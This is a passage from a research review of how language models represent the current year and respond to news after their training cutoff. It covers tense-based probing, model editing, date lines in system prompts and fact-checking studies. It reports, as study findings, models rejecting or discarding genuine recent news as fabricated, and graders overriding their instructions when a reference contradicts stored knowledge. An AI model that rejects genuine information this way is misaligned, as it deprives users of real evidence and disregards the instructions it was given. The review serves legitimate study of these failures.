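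GPT-4o's denials seem to have depended more on its supposed cutoff. Paleka and colleagues found that changing the date in the system prompt was enough to make it describe the Biden–Xi meeting confidently instead of denying it. Gemini 2.5 Flash may be similar. It gave July 2024 as its cutoff, its scores collapsed on news from June 2024, and it refused 99 per cent of questions about later news. In Jia's test, its recall ended at about the same time, more than half a year before the cutoff Google states.

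Gemini 2.5 Flash may have little knowledge of the second half of 2024, or it may decline to answer because it treats that period as past its cutoff. Both tests allow a model to decline, so they can't show which explanation is right. FinDendro's first task could, because it makes the model choose a value. If Gemini scored well above chance on facts from late 2024, that would mean it has knowledge of the period but declines to answer because it places its cutoff too early.

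Poor access to its own memory fits GPT-5 better, since it had the date right but misjudged individual facts. It does have some access, because it was right far more often on facts it claimed to know than on those it said it didn't know. Part of this difference arises because some of the facts it disclaimed date from after its cutoff, but the gap was still 18 percentage points when Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same periods. They couldn't tell how much of the remaining error came from caution. Asking GPT-5 for a probability instead of a yes-or-no claim would help, because if it gave its guesses a 60 per cent chance of being right and 60 per cent of them were, its assessment of its own memory would be quite accurate.

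## How models represent the current year

A model that gives the right year when asked may only have learned a phrase, as some models seem to have done with their cutoffs. One way to check is to see what date the model assumes while writing about something else. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University did this using verb tense. Writers of English use the past tense for years that are over, so the verb a model chooses after "In 2024 there" shows whether it treats 2024 as over. In most of the models they tested, putting a year in the system prompt changed the date the model gave when asked far more often than it changed the tense.

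### Asking for the year and watching the verb

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. To measure it, the researchers used ten prompts, took the model's most probable answer to each, and rounded the average to a whole year. Assistants got questions and requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?", while base models, which only continue text, got openings such as "Today, the year is".

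The associative current year comes from the prompt "In [year] there", with one year after another filled in. For each year, the researchers added up the probability that the next word is "was" or "were", and did the same for "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year for which the second total is larger:

P(was or were | In [year] there) < P(is, are or will | In [year] there)

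The measure groups present and future verbs together because "In 2025 there is" can begin a sentence about the present or about an election later that year. In each of the 13 base models tested, the five verbs had more than 90 per cent of the probability on average, so the measure leaves out little of it.

The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" | Larger total |
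|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.83 | 0.11 | Past |
| 2022 | 0.71 | 0.22 | Past |
| 2023 | 0.49 | 0.44 | Past |
| 2024 | 0.24 | 0.69 | Present or future |
| 2025 | 0.12 | 0.81 | Present or future |

This model's associative year is 2024, but 2023 was close behind. Moving 0.03 from the 2024 column to the 2023 column would change the associative year to 2023, so a one-year difference between two models may mean very little.

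The pattern doesn't depend on the word "there". Tense also switched from past to present or future with six other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically". For these, the researchers counted verbs from a dictionary list. They also tested sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2024", and compared the probabilities of whole sentences. The probabilities of both the past and present versions rose as the year approached the cutoff, then dropped sharply. Van Adrichem and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but a drop in both versions may mostly show that years after the cutoff are rare in the training text.

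### Tense follows the pretraining data

The associative year matched the year the training data ended for four of the 13 base models. It was off by one year for seven models and by two years for the other two, FalconRW and RedPajama. For eight of these nine models, it was too early. The average error across all 13 models was 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity test from *Dated Data*.

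Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error, but only to nine months. The average would be under five months without one model, OLMo 2 7B, which switched tense at January 2029, five years late.

Tense may be a better guide than perplexity to how recent a model's training data is, because old web pages distort it less. A page from 2019 can lower a model's perplexity on the 2019 wording of an article, but it can't contain a past-tense report about 2022. A model that writes "In 2022 there were" probably learned this from text written in or after 2022.

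The two OLMo 2 models allow a more direct check because their training data is public. They were pretrained first on a large general collection of web text, then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. The researchers counted verbs in samples of both collections. One count covered only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and the other covered any sentence with both "in [year]" and one of the five verbs. They then calculated the associative year from these counts.

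| Source of the associative year | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

Both counts moved later in the second stage for both models. The associative year was fairly stable within each stage and persisted after post-training. This is good evidence that the models learn the associative year from how people write about each year, though the researchers did not retrain a model on altered pretraining text to prove it.

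### The declarative year follows the post-training data

Before post-training, the declarative year is hardly a belief. After both stages of pretraining, OLMo 2 1B gave answers averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts, and the year it chose had a probability of only about 6 per cent. This is reasonable for a program that continues documents, because someone could have written "Today, the year is" at any time, and nothing in the prompt shows that the document is recent.

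After supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations, OLMo 2 1B instead gave 2023 for all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60 per cent. The larger OLMo 2 7B changed its answer from 2016 to 2023. The data for both models ended in 2023, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning conversations.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B again on altered conversations to separate the effect of learning to answer questions from the effect of the years in the data. They first removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 per cent of the data. This model consistently gave 2021 as the current year, but with a probability of only 19 per cent. A control model fine-tuned on the full data gave 2023 with a probability of 47.5 per cent. Learning to follow instructions was enough to make the model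 settle on one year, but that year came from pretraining and was two years too early.

Eight models were also trained on conversations in which every number from 1000 to 9999 was shifted by a fixed amount, ranging from minus 35 to plus 200 across the models. Seven gave exactly the shifted year as the current year, and the eighth was off by one year. The model trained with 200 added gave the current year as 2223. The conversations were otherwise the same, so the declarative year depends heavily on the numbers that appear in post-training.

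### Tracing the two years inside a model

The researchers next looked for the computation behind each year in OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Their method resembles the activation patching that Hossain and colleagues used on former office-holders, but it copies only the value along a single direction rather than all of a token's activations at a layer. That value is one number calculated from the activations. A training procedure searches for the direction that works best.

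Researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "In 1850, there" and "In 2100, there". They copied the activation's value along a single direction from the second run into the first and checked whether the predicted verb changed from past to present or future tense. They found a direction that controlled the tense at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22.

Controls make it unlikely that the search would have found such a direction regardless of the model or prompts. A random direction gave the expected tense in 14 per cent of cases, which is the share in which both prompts called for the same tense anyway. The search found nothing in a copy of the model with random weights, and copying from prompts such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed.

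Copying from sums such as "50 * 2 + 1066 is" worked in the early layers but much less well in the later ones. The model apparently first treats any number that looks like a year as a possible year, and only later separates dates from other numbers.

In a cruder test, the researchers set part of the model's computation to zero, five layers at a time, and measured the change in tense. The results matched the earlier finding, with the largest effects coming from early layers at the year and late layers at the final word of the prompt, where the model chooses the verb. The direction they found therefore seems to represent whether the year in the prompt is in the past, but it does not show where the weights store the boundary between past and present.

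For the declarative year, the same crude test used four forms of prompt. Two asked for today's date and two for the current year, with one of each pair written as a question and the other as a label to complete. Every form had ten sets of worked examples in front. The important layers and words were fairly constant within each form but differed between forms. Removing the computation at the first token often had the largest effect, even when that token had nothing to do with time, probably because models attend heavily to the first token whatever it is.

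van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the declarative year has no consistent pathway. The evidence for a difference is good, but the comparison is uneven. Every tense prompt contains a year, which gives the researchers an obvious place to look, and a question about today's date doesn't. The more precise search for a single direction also covered only tense.

### Giving a model a new year

To test the effect of a date in the system prompt, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on conversations with the system prompt "The current year is 2023". They then replaced 2023 with each target year from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the target in 94.6 per cent of cases and the associative year in 1.7 per cent. When the model was fine-tuned without the system prompt, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 per cent, so this small model needed training with the date line even to repeat it reliably.

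Most of the target years behind the 1.7 per cent figure are ones no product would use. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt contained, so it could match at most twelve of the 351 targets. It matched six (1.7 per cent), which is about half of the target years near the cutoff and none of the rest. One match was 2029, six years after the data ended, which is further ahead than most products need.

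With 2029 in the prompt, the model first switched tense in the right place, but its predictions across all the years from 1900 to 2250 were worse than equal odds. The researchers measured this with a cross-entropy for tense, which is the average of −log P(correct tense) over those years, so lower is better. The model scored 0.91, while a model that gave both tenses equal odds every time would score 0.69.

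The researchers then checked tense use in the eight models fine-tuned on data with shifted years. They also edited the weights directly with two existing methods. They used ROME, which changes a single fact, on the declarative year, and MEMIT, which changes many associations at once, on the link between years and tenses. Each cell below gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

| Target year | Dated system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | ROME, for the declarative year | MEMIT, for tense |
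|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
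| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Fine-tuning moved the associative year forwards by up to 27 years but never back past 2020. The pretraining text probably contains too many past-tense sentences about 1988 or 2008 for brief fine-tuning to outweigh, and far fewer about the 2030s. This is somewhat encouraging, because models in use need to move forwards. But the models with targets of 2041 and 2058 had the worst cross-entropy in the experiment (1.24 and 1.52), so they used tense erratically.

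MEMIT worked much better on tense. When tested on sentences with a different form from those used to make the edit, it brought the associative year to within six years of every target, with a cross-entropy of 0.10 or less. The declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

That separation is weaker evidence for two independent representations than it seems, because edits of this kind seldom change the model's answers to related questions. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that an edit making Lyon the capital of France should also change those answers, and that current methods, including ROME and MEMIT, don't do this. An edit to tense might therefore not change the declarative year even if the model normally connected the two. The results from prompting and fine-tuning don't have this problem.

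### Larger models

The researchers repeated the prompting test on OLMo 2 7B and nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
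| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen3.5 9B is the clearest example of partial updating. It always gave the year stated in the prompt, but its tense matched that year for only four of the 351 targets. Such a model could tell a user that it is 2026 and still write about 2025 as if it were in the future.

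Qwen3.5 27B is the main exception. Its tense matched 187 of the targets, most of which must have been decades or centuries from its cutoff, so a prompt can change the tense that some models use. van Adrichem and colleagues stress that no model shifted its tense nearly as reliably as the best ones shifted their answers, and that size did not help consistently. Both points are right, but the largest Qwen model did far better than the 9B version, and OLMo 2 7B did better than OLMo 2 1B. The much larger models behind today's chat products could do better still, or they could resemble Gemma 3 27B, which did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both measures.

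The tense used by Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B matched the target slightly or considerably more often than their answers did. So the declarative year isn't always easier to change than the year implied by a model's tense.

### Does an old year affect more than tense?

In several open models, a line in the system prompt can correct what the model says about the year while its grammar still follows the date its training data ended. A similar split might explain why Gemini 3 sometimes had the right date in its prompt and still treated current news as fiction. A stored boundary between past and future that the prompt doesn't change would produce that kind of mistake. But nobody has measured Gemini's associative year, and the tense a model uses after a year may have little to do with how it judges news.

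Two of the study's own experiments give reasons to doubt that the models have a general sense of the present. In the first, the prompt named an event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, after the OLMo 2 training data ended, so a model with a general sense of the present should have continued with "will" or "are". The OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense for all 29 events, including the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. This is the reverse of Gemini's error, since it treats events after the cutoff as if they had already happened. The word "during" may simply suggest a report of something that took place. Either way, the models did not treat a named event in 2026 the way they treated the prompt "In 2026 there".

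The second experiment asked for the most recent case of 18 recurring things, such as the latest Summer Olympics or the latest British prime minister. A model that names Pyeongchang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4 per cent of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81 per cent. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54 per cent of the prompts and gave the current answer for 25 per cent. The models' answers implied an earlier year than their use of tense did, which fits the evidence that models favour older office-holders. These models don't have a single stored year that a date in the prompt could correct.

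A model's activations can also indicate when it learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model in six successive stages and then estimating from its activations when it had learned about an entity. A simple classifier could distinguish entities learned in the first stage from those learned in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for entities the classifier had not been trained on. This signal reflects the order of training rather than calendar dates, but a model might use it to distinguish recently learned material from older material.

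Studies of larger models suggest that a date in the prompt can affect some of their language use. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested whether a model with an imposed cutoff around 2010 would define words by their older meanings, such as "TikTok" as the sound of a clock rather than a video app. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded in about 70 per cent of such cases. The test was lenient, since the definition only had to move closer to the older meaning. It also asked about the word directly, which is more like asking a model what year it is than seeing which tense it uses unprompted.

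The effect of a date also varies by subject. In the forecasting test by Li and colleagues, telling models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 91 per cent of the gap in performance on business questions, but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. Frequent patterns in the training text also seem to make a model's use of tense harder to change, so the two results may have a similar cause. Asai and colleagues found that having a model recall relevant facts before answering helped most where an imposed cutoff affected the answer indirectly. Perhaps a date has more influence once the model has written out some of its implications.

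A date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models questions whose answers don't depend on the date, and changed only the date in the system prompt, using every day of 2024. Between the best and worst days, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on arithmetic problems. No date was better overall, and a date that raised one model's score was no more likely than chance to raise another's. In a test over one week, GPT-5.1's scores also varied by up to 4 points depending on the date.

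*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports similar results from comparing plausible dates between 2024 and 2026 in six open models. When the date changed, a median of 6.6 per cent of answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 points.

The date line influences the rest of a model's output, but much of that influence is unrelated to the date's meaning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that rewording the system prompt changed accuracy about as much as changing the date did. OLMo 2 1B's associative year varied between 2019 and 2030 without following the target, and some of that variation may be noise of this kind.

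Another technique might shift several signs of the date at once. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, averaged a model's activations while it wrote as if in an earlier era, subtracted the average for modern writing, and added the difference to its activations as it wrote new answers. With the difference for 1500 to 1700 added, the model began to use words such as "thou" and "hath", and its moral and cosmological outlook also shifted. Nobody has shown that this works for the current year, and it would be harder because the English of 2026 hardly differs from that of 2024.

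Researchers could test the link to disbelief directly in open models. They could give a model the correct date, show it genuine and invented reports of events after its cutoff, and record how often it calls each kind fictional. They could then use MEMIT to move the model's associative year forwards and repeat the test. If the model accepted more of the genuine reports after the edit, but no more of the invented ones, the boundary behind its choice of tense would be part of the cause of its disbelief. If nothing changed, the cause would more likely lie elsewhere, for instance in training that leads models to expect tests.

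## Real news judged to be fabricated

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed four recent models genuine and invented news articles from after their training and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged nearly all the invented articles, but also almost half of the genuine ones.

### The verification test

Zhang and Stadie study forecasting systems, which search for news and then predict something such as a share price. They collected real financial news from four two-week periods between February and July 2026. To check that this period was new to the models, they tested the models on 20 events from 2026 without giving them any documents, and every model answered "unknown" every time.

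The test used 195 sets of five passages, four from genuine articles and one from an invented article. A model received one passage of about 220 words at a time. The prompt contained the date, a statement that the passage came from an archive of news published up to that day, and the question "Is it fabricated (not a genuine published article)?" It also contained instructions to judge the content and to expect recent dates. The model had to answer true or false with a short reason, and it could not search.

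The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two. They assume that one article in twenty is invented.

| Model | Invented articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged article is invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 | 9% |
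| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 | 7% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1 | 10% |

Zhang and Stadie attribute the false alarms to the training cutoff. A model can't check an event that is missing from its training data, so it can't tell real news of that event from invented news. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test the models on genuine news from before the cutoff. The passages were also fragments, and the prompt did not name the outlet, so the models might have flagged some older news too.

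The models also had no option to answer "can't tell," so some of the flags may be forced choices by a model that would otherwise have chosen it.

### What a flag is worth

For the four models together, the likelihood ratio is 97.9/45.7, or about 2.1, so a flag roughly doubles the odds that an article is invented.

Suppose a search returns 1,000 articles, of which 50 are fabricated. The models would flag 49 of those 50, along with 434 of the 950 genuine articles. Only about one in ten flagged articles (49 of 483) would be fabricated. If one article in a hundred were fabricated, only about one in fifty flagged articles would be. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when at least nearly a third of all the articles are fabricated.

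The absence of a flag is much more informative, since only about one of the 517 articles that passed would be invented. That estimate applies only to wholly invented articles like those in the test, and a user who trusted only the articles that passed would miss nearly half of the real news.

Zhang and Stadie measured this harm by having three of the models remove every passage they judged fabricated before making a forecast. The models discarded 34 per cent of the genuine passages, and 47 per cent of the genuine articles in a separate set of fresh news. In 5 per cent of cases they had no passages left. When no invented articles were present, this filtering changed 27 per cent of the decisions derived from the forecasts, compared with 18 per cent when the researchers ran the unfiltered system again.

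The models can still tell real articles from fabricated ones quite well. When the researchers told them that exactly one of the five passages was invented, they picked the right one in 94 per cent of the sets, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The main problem is therefore that the models call an article fabricated on too little evidence. Telling them the number of fakes removes that problem, but nobody reading the news knows that number.

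### A question that invites suspicion

The wording of the question probably accounts for some of the false alarms. People seldom ask whether a passage is fabricated unless they have some reason to doubt it, and published answers to such questions are mostly negative. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count in which only 11 per cent of verdicts from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact were "true" or "mostly true", compared with 29 per cent at Snopes, another such site. A model trained on fact-checks like these may lean towards judging a passage fabricated simply because it is asked the question.

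Zhang and Stadie used only one wording. Asking whether the same passages were genuine would show how much of the 46 per cent depends on that wording.

A study that used a rating scale found less outright rejection. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, gave GPT-4o mini 40 true and 240 false claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff. The model rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while answering as one of 50 simulated American adults. True claims averaged 4.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the model was mostly undecided about them. False claims averaged 3.25. A model that is undecided but slightly suspicious will call the news fake if it has to answer yes or no.

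The same study shows that a prompt can make a model doubt true claims. Guo and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash about persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. Among claims the model reported having no facts about, its average rating of true ones then fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones did not fall. With an added reminder that a persuasion tactic doesn't make a claim false, the model separated true from false claims better than it had without any instruction. GPT-4o mini improved even without the reminder.

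These results make it slightly more plausible that training against manipulation causes disbelief, as some people suspect happened with Gemini 3. However, the results come from giving a short prompt to an earlier Gemini model, not from training.

### Acting on an article the model calls fake

Zhang and Stadie also asked models to forecast share prices and prediction-market outcomes, with an invented article placed first among the five passages. When a model's original forecast contradicted the article, its new forecast agreed with the article in 82 per cent of stock cases and 74 per cent of prediction-market cases. Without the article, only 17 per cent of the opposing stock forecasts reversed by chance when the questions were run again, and only 5 per cent of the prediction-market forecasts did.

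Claude Sonnet 5 was the most suspicious model in the verification test, yet it followed the invented article in 75 per cent of the opposing stock forecasts. GPT-5.6 did so in 87 per cent, although it had also flagged every invented article when asked. When the article pointed the wrong way, the share of stock forecasts with the correct direction fell from 50 to 15 per cent.

The models seldom wrote down any doubt. A language model judged that 95 per cent of the short explanations given with the simplest systems' forecasts relied on the invented event, and only 6 per cent questioned whether it had happened. The forecasting prompt had included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and an instruction to weigh it critically.

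One reason for the difference is that the two questions went to the model in separate calls, so no forecast had a verdict of "fabricated" in its context. The forecasting prompt also required a number regardless of the quality of the evidence.

A model could also doubt an article and still be right to follow it. Suppose it would forecast a rise of 1 per cent without the article, and a fall of 4 per cent if it knew the article was genuine. If p is the probability that the article is genuine, the expected return is:

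(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p

The expected change is negative whenever p, the probability that the article is real, is above 20 per cent. A model that gave the article only a 40 per cent chance of being real should forecast a fall of 1 per cent, even though it would say the article was fabricated if asked. If only one article in twenty is invented, following surprising news is usually correct. On this view, judging such news to be fabricated is often worse than following it.

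It is less clear that the models discount the article because they doubt it. Only 6 per cent of the explanations mentioned doubt, and the figure should be higher if the models reasoned this way, although the prompt allowed only two or three sentences. In a further experiment, two invented articles supported opposite price movements. The explanations mentioned the conflict 83 per cent of the time, but none of the 614 hedged on which way the price would go.

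Writing down doubts didn't help much in a more elaborate system either. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents search and forecast separately and a supervising model reviews their work. In 29 per cent of the runs with an invented article, the supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system replaced the agents' average with the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so the supervisor had no way to act on a moderate doubt.

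Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, found a similar gap within single conversations. They gave models a growing set of documents on subjects such as health and finance, some of them misleading, then asked them to reconcile the evidence and finally make a recommendation. Acknowledging the contradictions did not make the models' advice safer. Of the four main models, Mistral 7B acknowledged them least and gave the safest recommendations. The models were mostly small and open, and the automated judges agreed poorly with people about what was dangerous, so only the general pattern, which a smaller set of human ratings supported, is worth relying on.

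Kaufman's conversations with Gemini 3 Pro had the same combination of private doubt and ordinary use.

### When a supplied document wins

Research on conflicts between stored knowledge and supplied documents has mostly found that models follow the document. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) first asked models questions without any documents, then supplied a real document with the right answer for each question a model got wrong. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla had contracted malaria in 1873, and then received a passage saying it was cholera.

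The three main models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. They switched to the right answer about 77 per cent of the time. Most of their errors were new wrong answers, which suggests the models misread the document more often than they rejected it.

Resistance was more common when the model's wrong answer also appeared in the document. News of a change in office often contains the outdated answer, since a report on a new chief executive usually names the previous one. Kortukov and colleagues did not test such news, and the models they used are now old.

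In one earlier experiment, models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time when a document contradicted it, while in another they switched to the document's answer about 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes this difference to the quality of the documents. The first experiment used existing passages with the names swapped, which left clues that something was wrong, and the second used fluent new text.

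Jeripity Venkata argues that other disagreements come from comparing different situations. The model may receive only a document and a question, it may already have committed to an answer, or the task may specify which source to trust. The paper tests all three by asking about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and supplying one false sentence as the document. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" refer to how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

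| Model | Document alone | After committing, obscure subjects | After committing, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

Stored certainty matters most in the middle two columns. A model that has already answered in its own words is less likely to change its answer, especially on a subject that probably appeared often in its training data. For GPT-5.5 and Claude, stating the model's previous answer in the prompt had much less effect than including that answer as an earlier turn of the conversation.

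The instruction had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When instructed to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, three of them almost always rejected it. Zhang and Stadie's two prompts differ in a similar way. The forecasting prompt restricts the model to the supplied evidence and what it could have known at the time, while the verification prompt casts doubt on the document itself. This difference may explain much of the contrast between how the models labeled the articles and how they used them.

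Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 resembles the situation in which models most resist contrary information, because Gemini had already said that it was 2024, and few facts are as familiar to a model as the year it assumes. But Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly resisted under those conditions, so they alone can't explain the behavior of Google's models.

Jeripity Venkata also tested whether facts with several competing versions in the training text are harder to update. The test used the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of such instability, and this number made no difference once the subject's popularity was taken into account. The question remains open for news, because a film's director doesn't change but the holder of a government post does, so frequent edits mean something different for the two kinds of entry.

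### New facts and replaced facts

Most of these experiments use claims that contradict something the model has learned, but much post-cutoff news does not. A report that a company has paid a fine adds a fact the model never learned, while a report of a new chief executive contradicts the name it learned. A report may also conflict with an assumption about the present, such as that the year is 2024.

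The verification test suggests that models can judge news to be fake even when it contradicts nothing they have learned. The models answered "unknown" when asked about events in 2026, so they probably had no conflicting information about much of this news, but they still flagged 46 per cent of the genuine passages. Some of those passages must have conflicted with something the models had learned, such as an old share price or the name of a former executive. Zhang and Stadie did not separate passages that contradicted learned facts from those that only added new ones. Doing so would show directly whether models accept new facts more readily than changes to old ones.

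There is good evidence from a related task, grading answers against a reference, that language models are more likely to reject answers that contradict what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the grader to judge only by the reference. In one example, they changed the reference for a question about a goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, so the grader should have marked "Lehmann" as correct.

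GPT-4o often marked such answers wrong. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, its accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, about the level of chance. On FreshQA, a set that includes questions about changing facts, it fell from 97.1 to 64.3 per cent. Plausible replacements lowered accuracy on FreshQA by 8.4 points, compared with 32.8 for random ones. The grader failed to follow its instructions more often when answers looked more absurd, which is consistent with chatbots' denials of the extraordinary news of Maduro's capture.

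The problem almost vanished when the replacement was a wrong answer that matched the grader's stored knowledge. The graders could therefore follow a false reference, but often failed to when it conflicted with that knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

Newer models did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. The version of Qwen3 30B trained to reason before answering also lost far less than the ordinary version. The experiment suggests that an older grader could mark a correct answer about recent events as wrong, which would make the model under test look less up to date than it is. It doesn't measure how often graders reject real recent facts, because the references it used were false.

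*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an extreme case, a model called Talkie with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. The developers measured how poorly it predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Descriptions of events after 1930 were harder for Talkie to predict, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, after which the difficulty levelled off. This measures how unfamiliar the wording and content were, and the developers did not test whether Talkie believes someone who tells it about a later event. When The Decoder asked it whether a second world war was coming, for *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also warned of tensions that could start one. That was a forecast, so it doesn't show whether the model would reject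 a report of the war. Talkie would also be an imperfect test of disbelief because some later text got into its training data, including information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud's remark that the model has no system prompt and can't work out its own cutoff.

### Fact-checking after the cutoff

Automated fact-checkers have the same difficulty with new claims, but the effect depends on the claims' source. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) tested models on 3,212 Snopes claims dated 2016 to 2024. Without search, GPT-4o separated true from false claims almost perfectly for the earlier years, but it did worse as the dates approached and passed its cutoff.

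PolitiFact claims showed the opposite trend, with the models doing better on more recent claims, even those from after their cutoffs. GPT-4o's plausibility ratings for true claims stayed fairly stable, while its ratings for false ones fell. Chen and colleagues looked through examples and concluded that recent false claims were more sensational and so easier to recognise without any knowledge of the events. A date after the cutoff therefore doesn't always make a true claim less believable to a model.

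These comparisons measure how well the models rank claims. Figures for how often models call true recent claims false are harder to find. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check academic citations, separates papers by date for this kind of comparison. One tool's detection rates for older and newer papers differed by no more than 2 per cent. A check that used only DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, did slightly better on newer papers because more of them include a DOI. These figures cover only the bad citations that the tools caught, so a tool could match them while rejecting many genuine new papers.

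Adding Google results to the context restored nearly perfect performance on the Snopes claims. Some of the improvement may have come from results that contained a fact-checker's verdict on the same claim, since popular rumours get a lot of coverage. No fact-checker will have assessed a true report published an hour ago, and there may be little other coverage to confirm it.

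## How deployed systems tell models about the present

A model can avoid calling an hour-old report false, even if it finds no other coverage, just by allowing for the time since its training text ended. Developers encourage this by adding the date, the training cutoff and sometimes a few news items to the context, and by giving the model rules about when to search.

### The date in the system prompt

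In the simplest method, the product's software adds a line giving the current date to the system prompt when a conversation starts. Willison quotes this line from Anthropic's prompt for Claude 4, with a placeholder for the date. *Claude Opus 4.7*, elvec1o's unofficial capture of a later prompt, shows the line filled in with Friday 17 April 2026.

Meta's prompt format for its open Llama 3.1 models has one line for the training cutoff and another for today's date. If the program running the model doesn't supply a date, the standard template fills in 26 July 2024. If a developer overlooks this, the system prompt will keep giving that date as today's.

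OpenAI adds the date even when developers reach its models through the API. Its guide *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to "Drop the current date" from their own prompts because the model already has it, so OpenAI must be putting it in the context. The date is in Coordinated Universal Time, so at 5 p.m. on New Year's Eve in Los Angeles, the model's date is already January 1. The guide suggests adding a local date where the difference matters.

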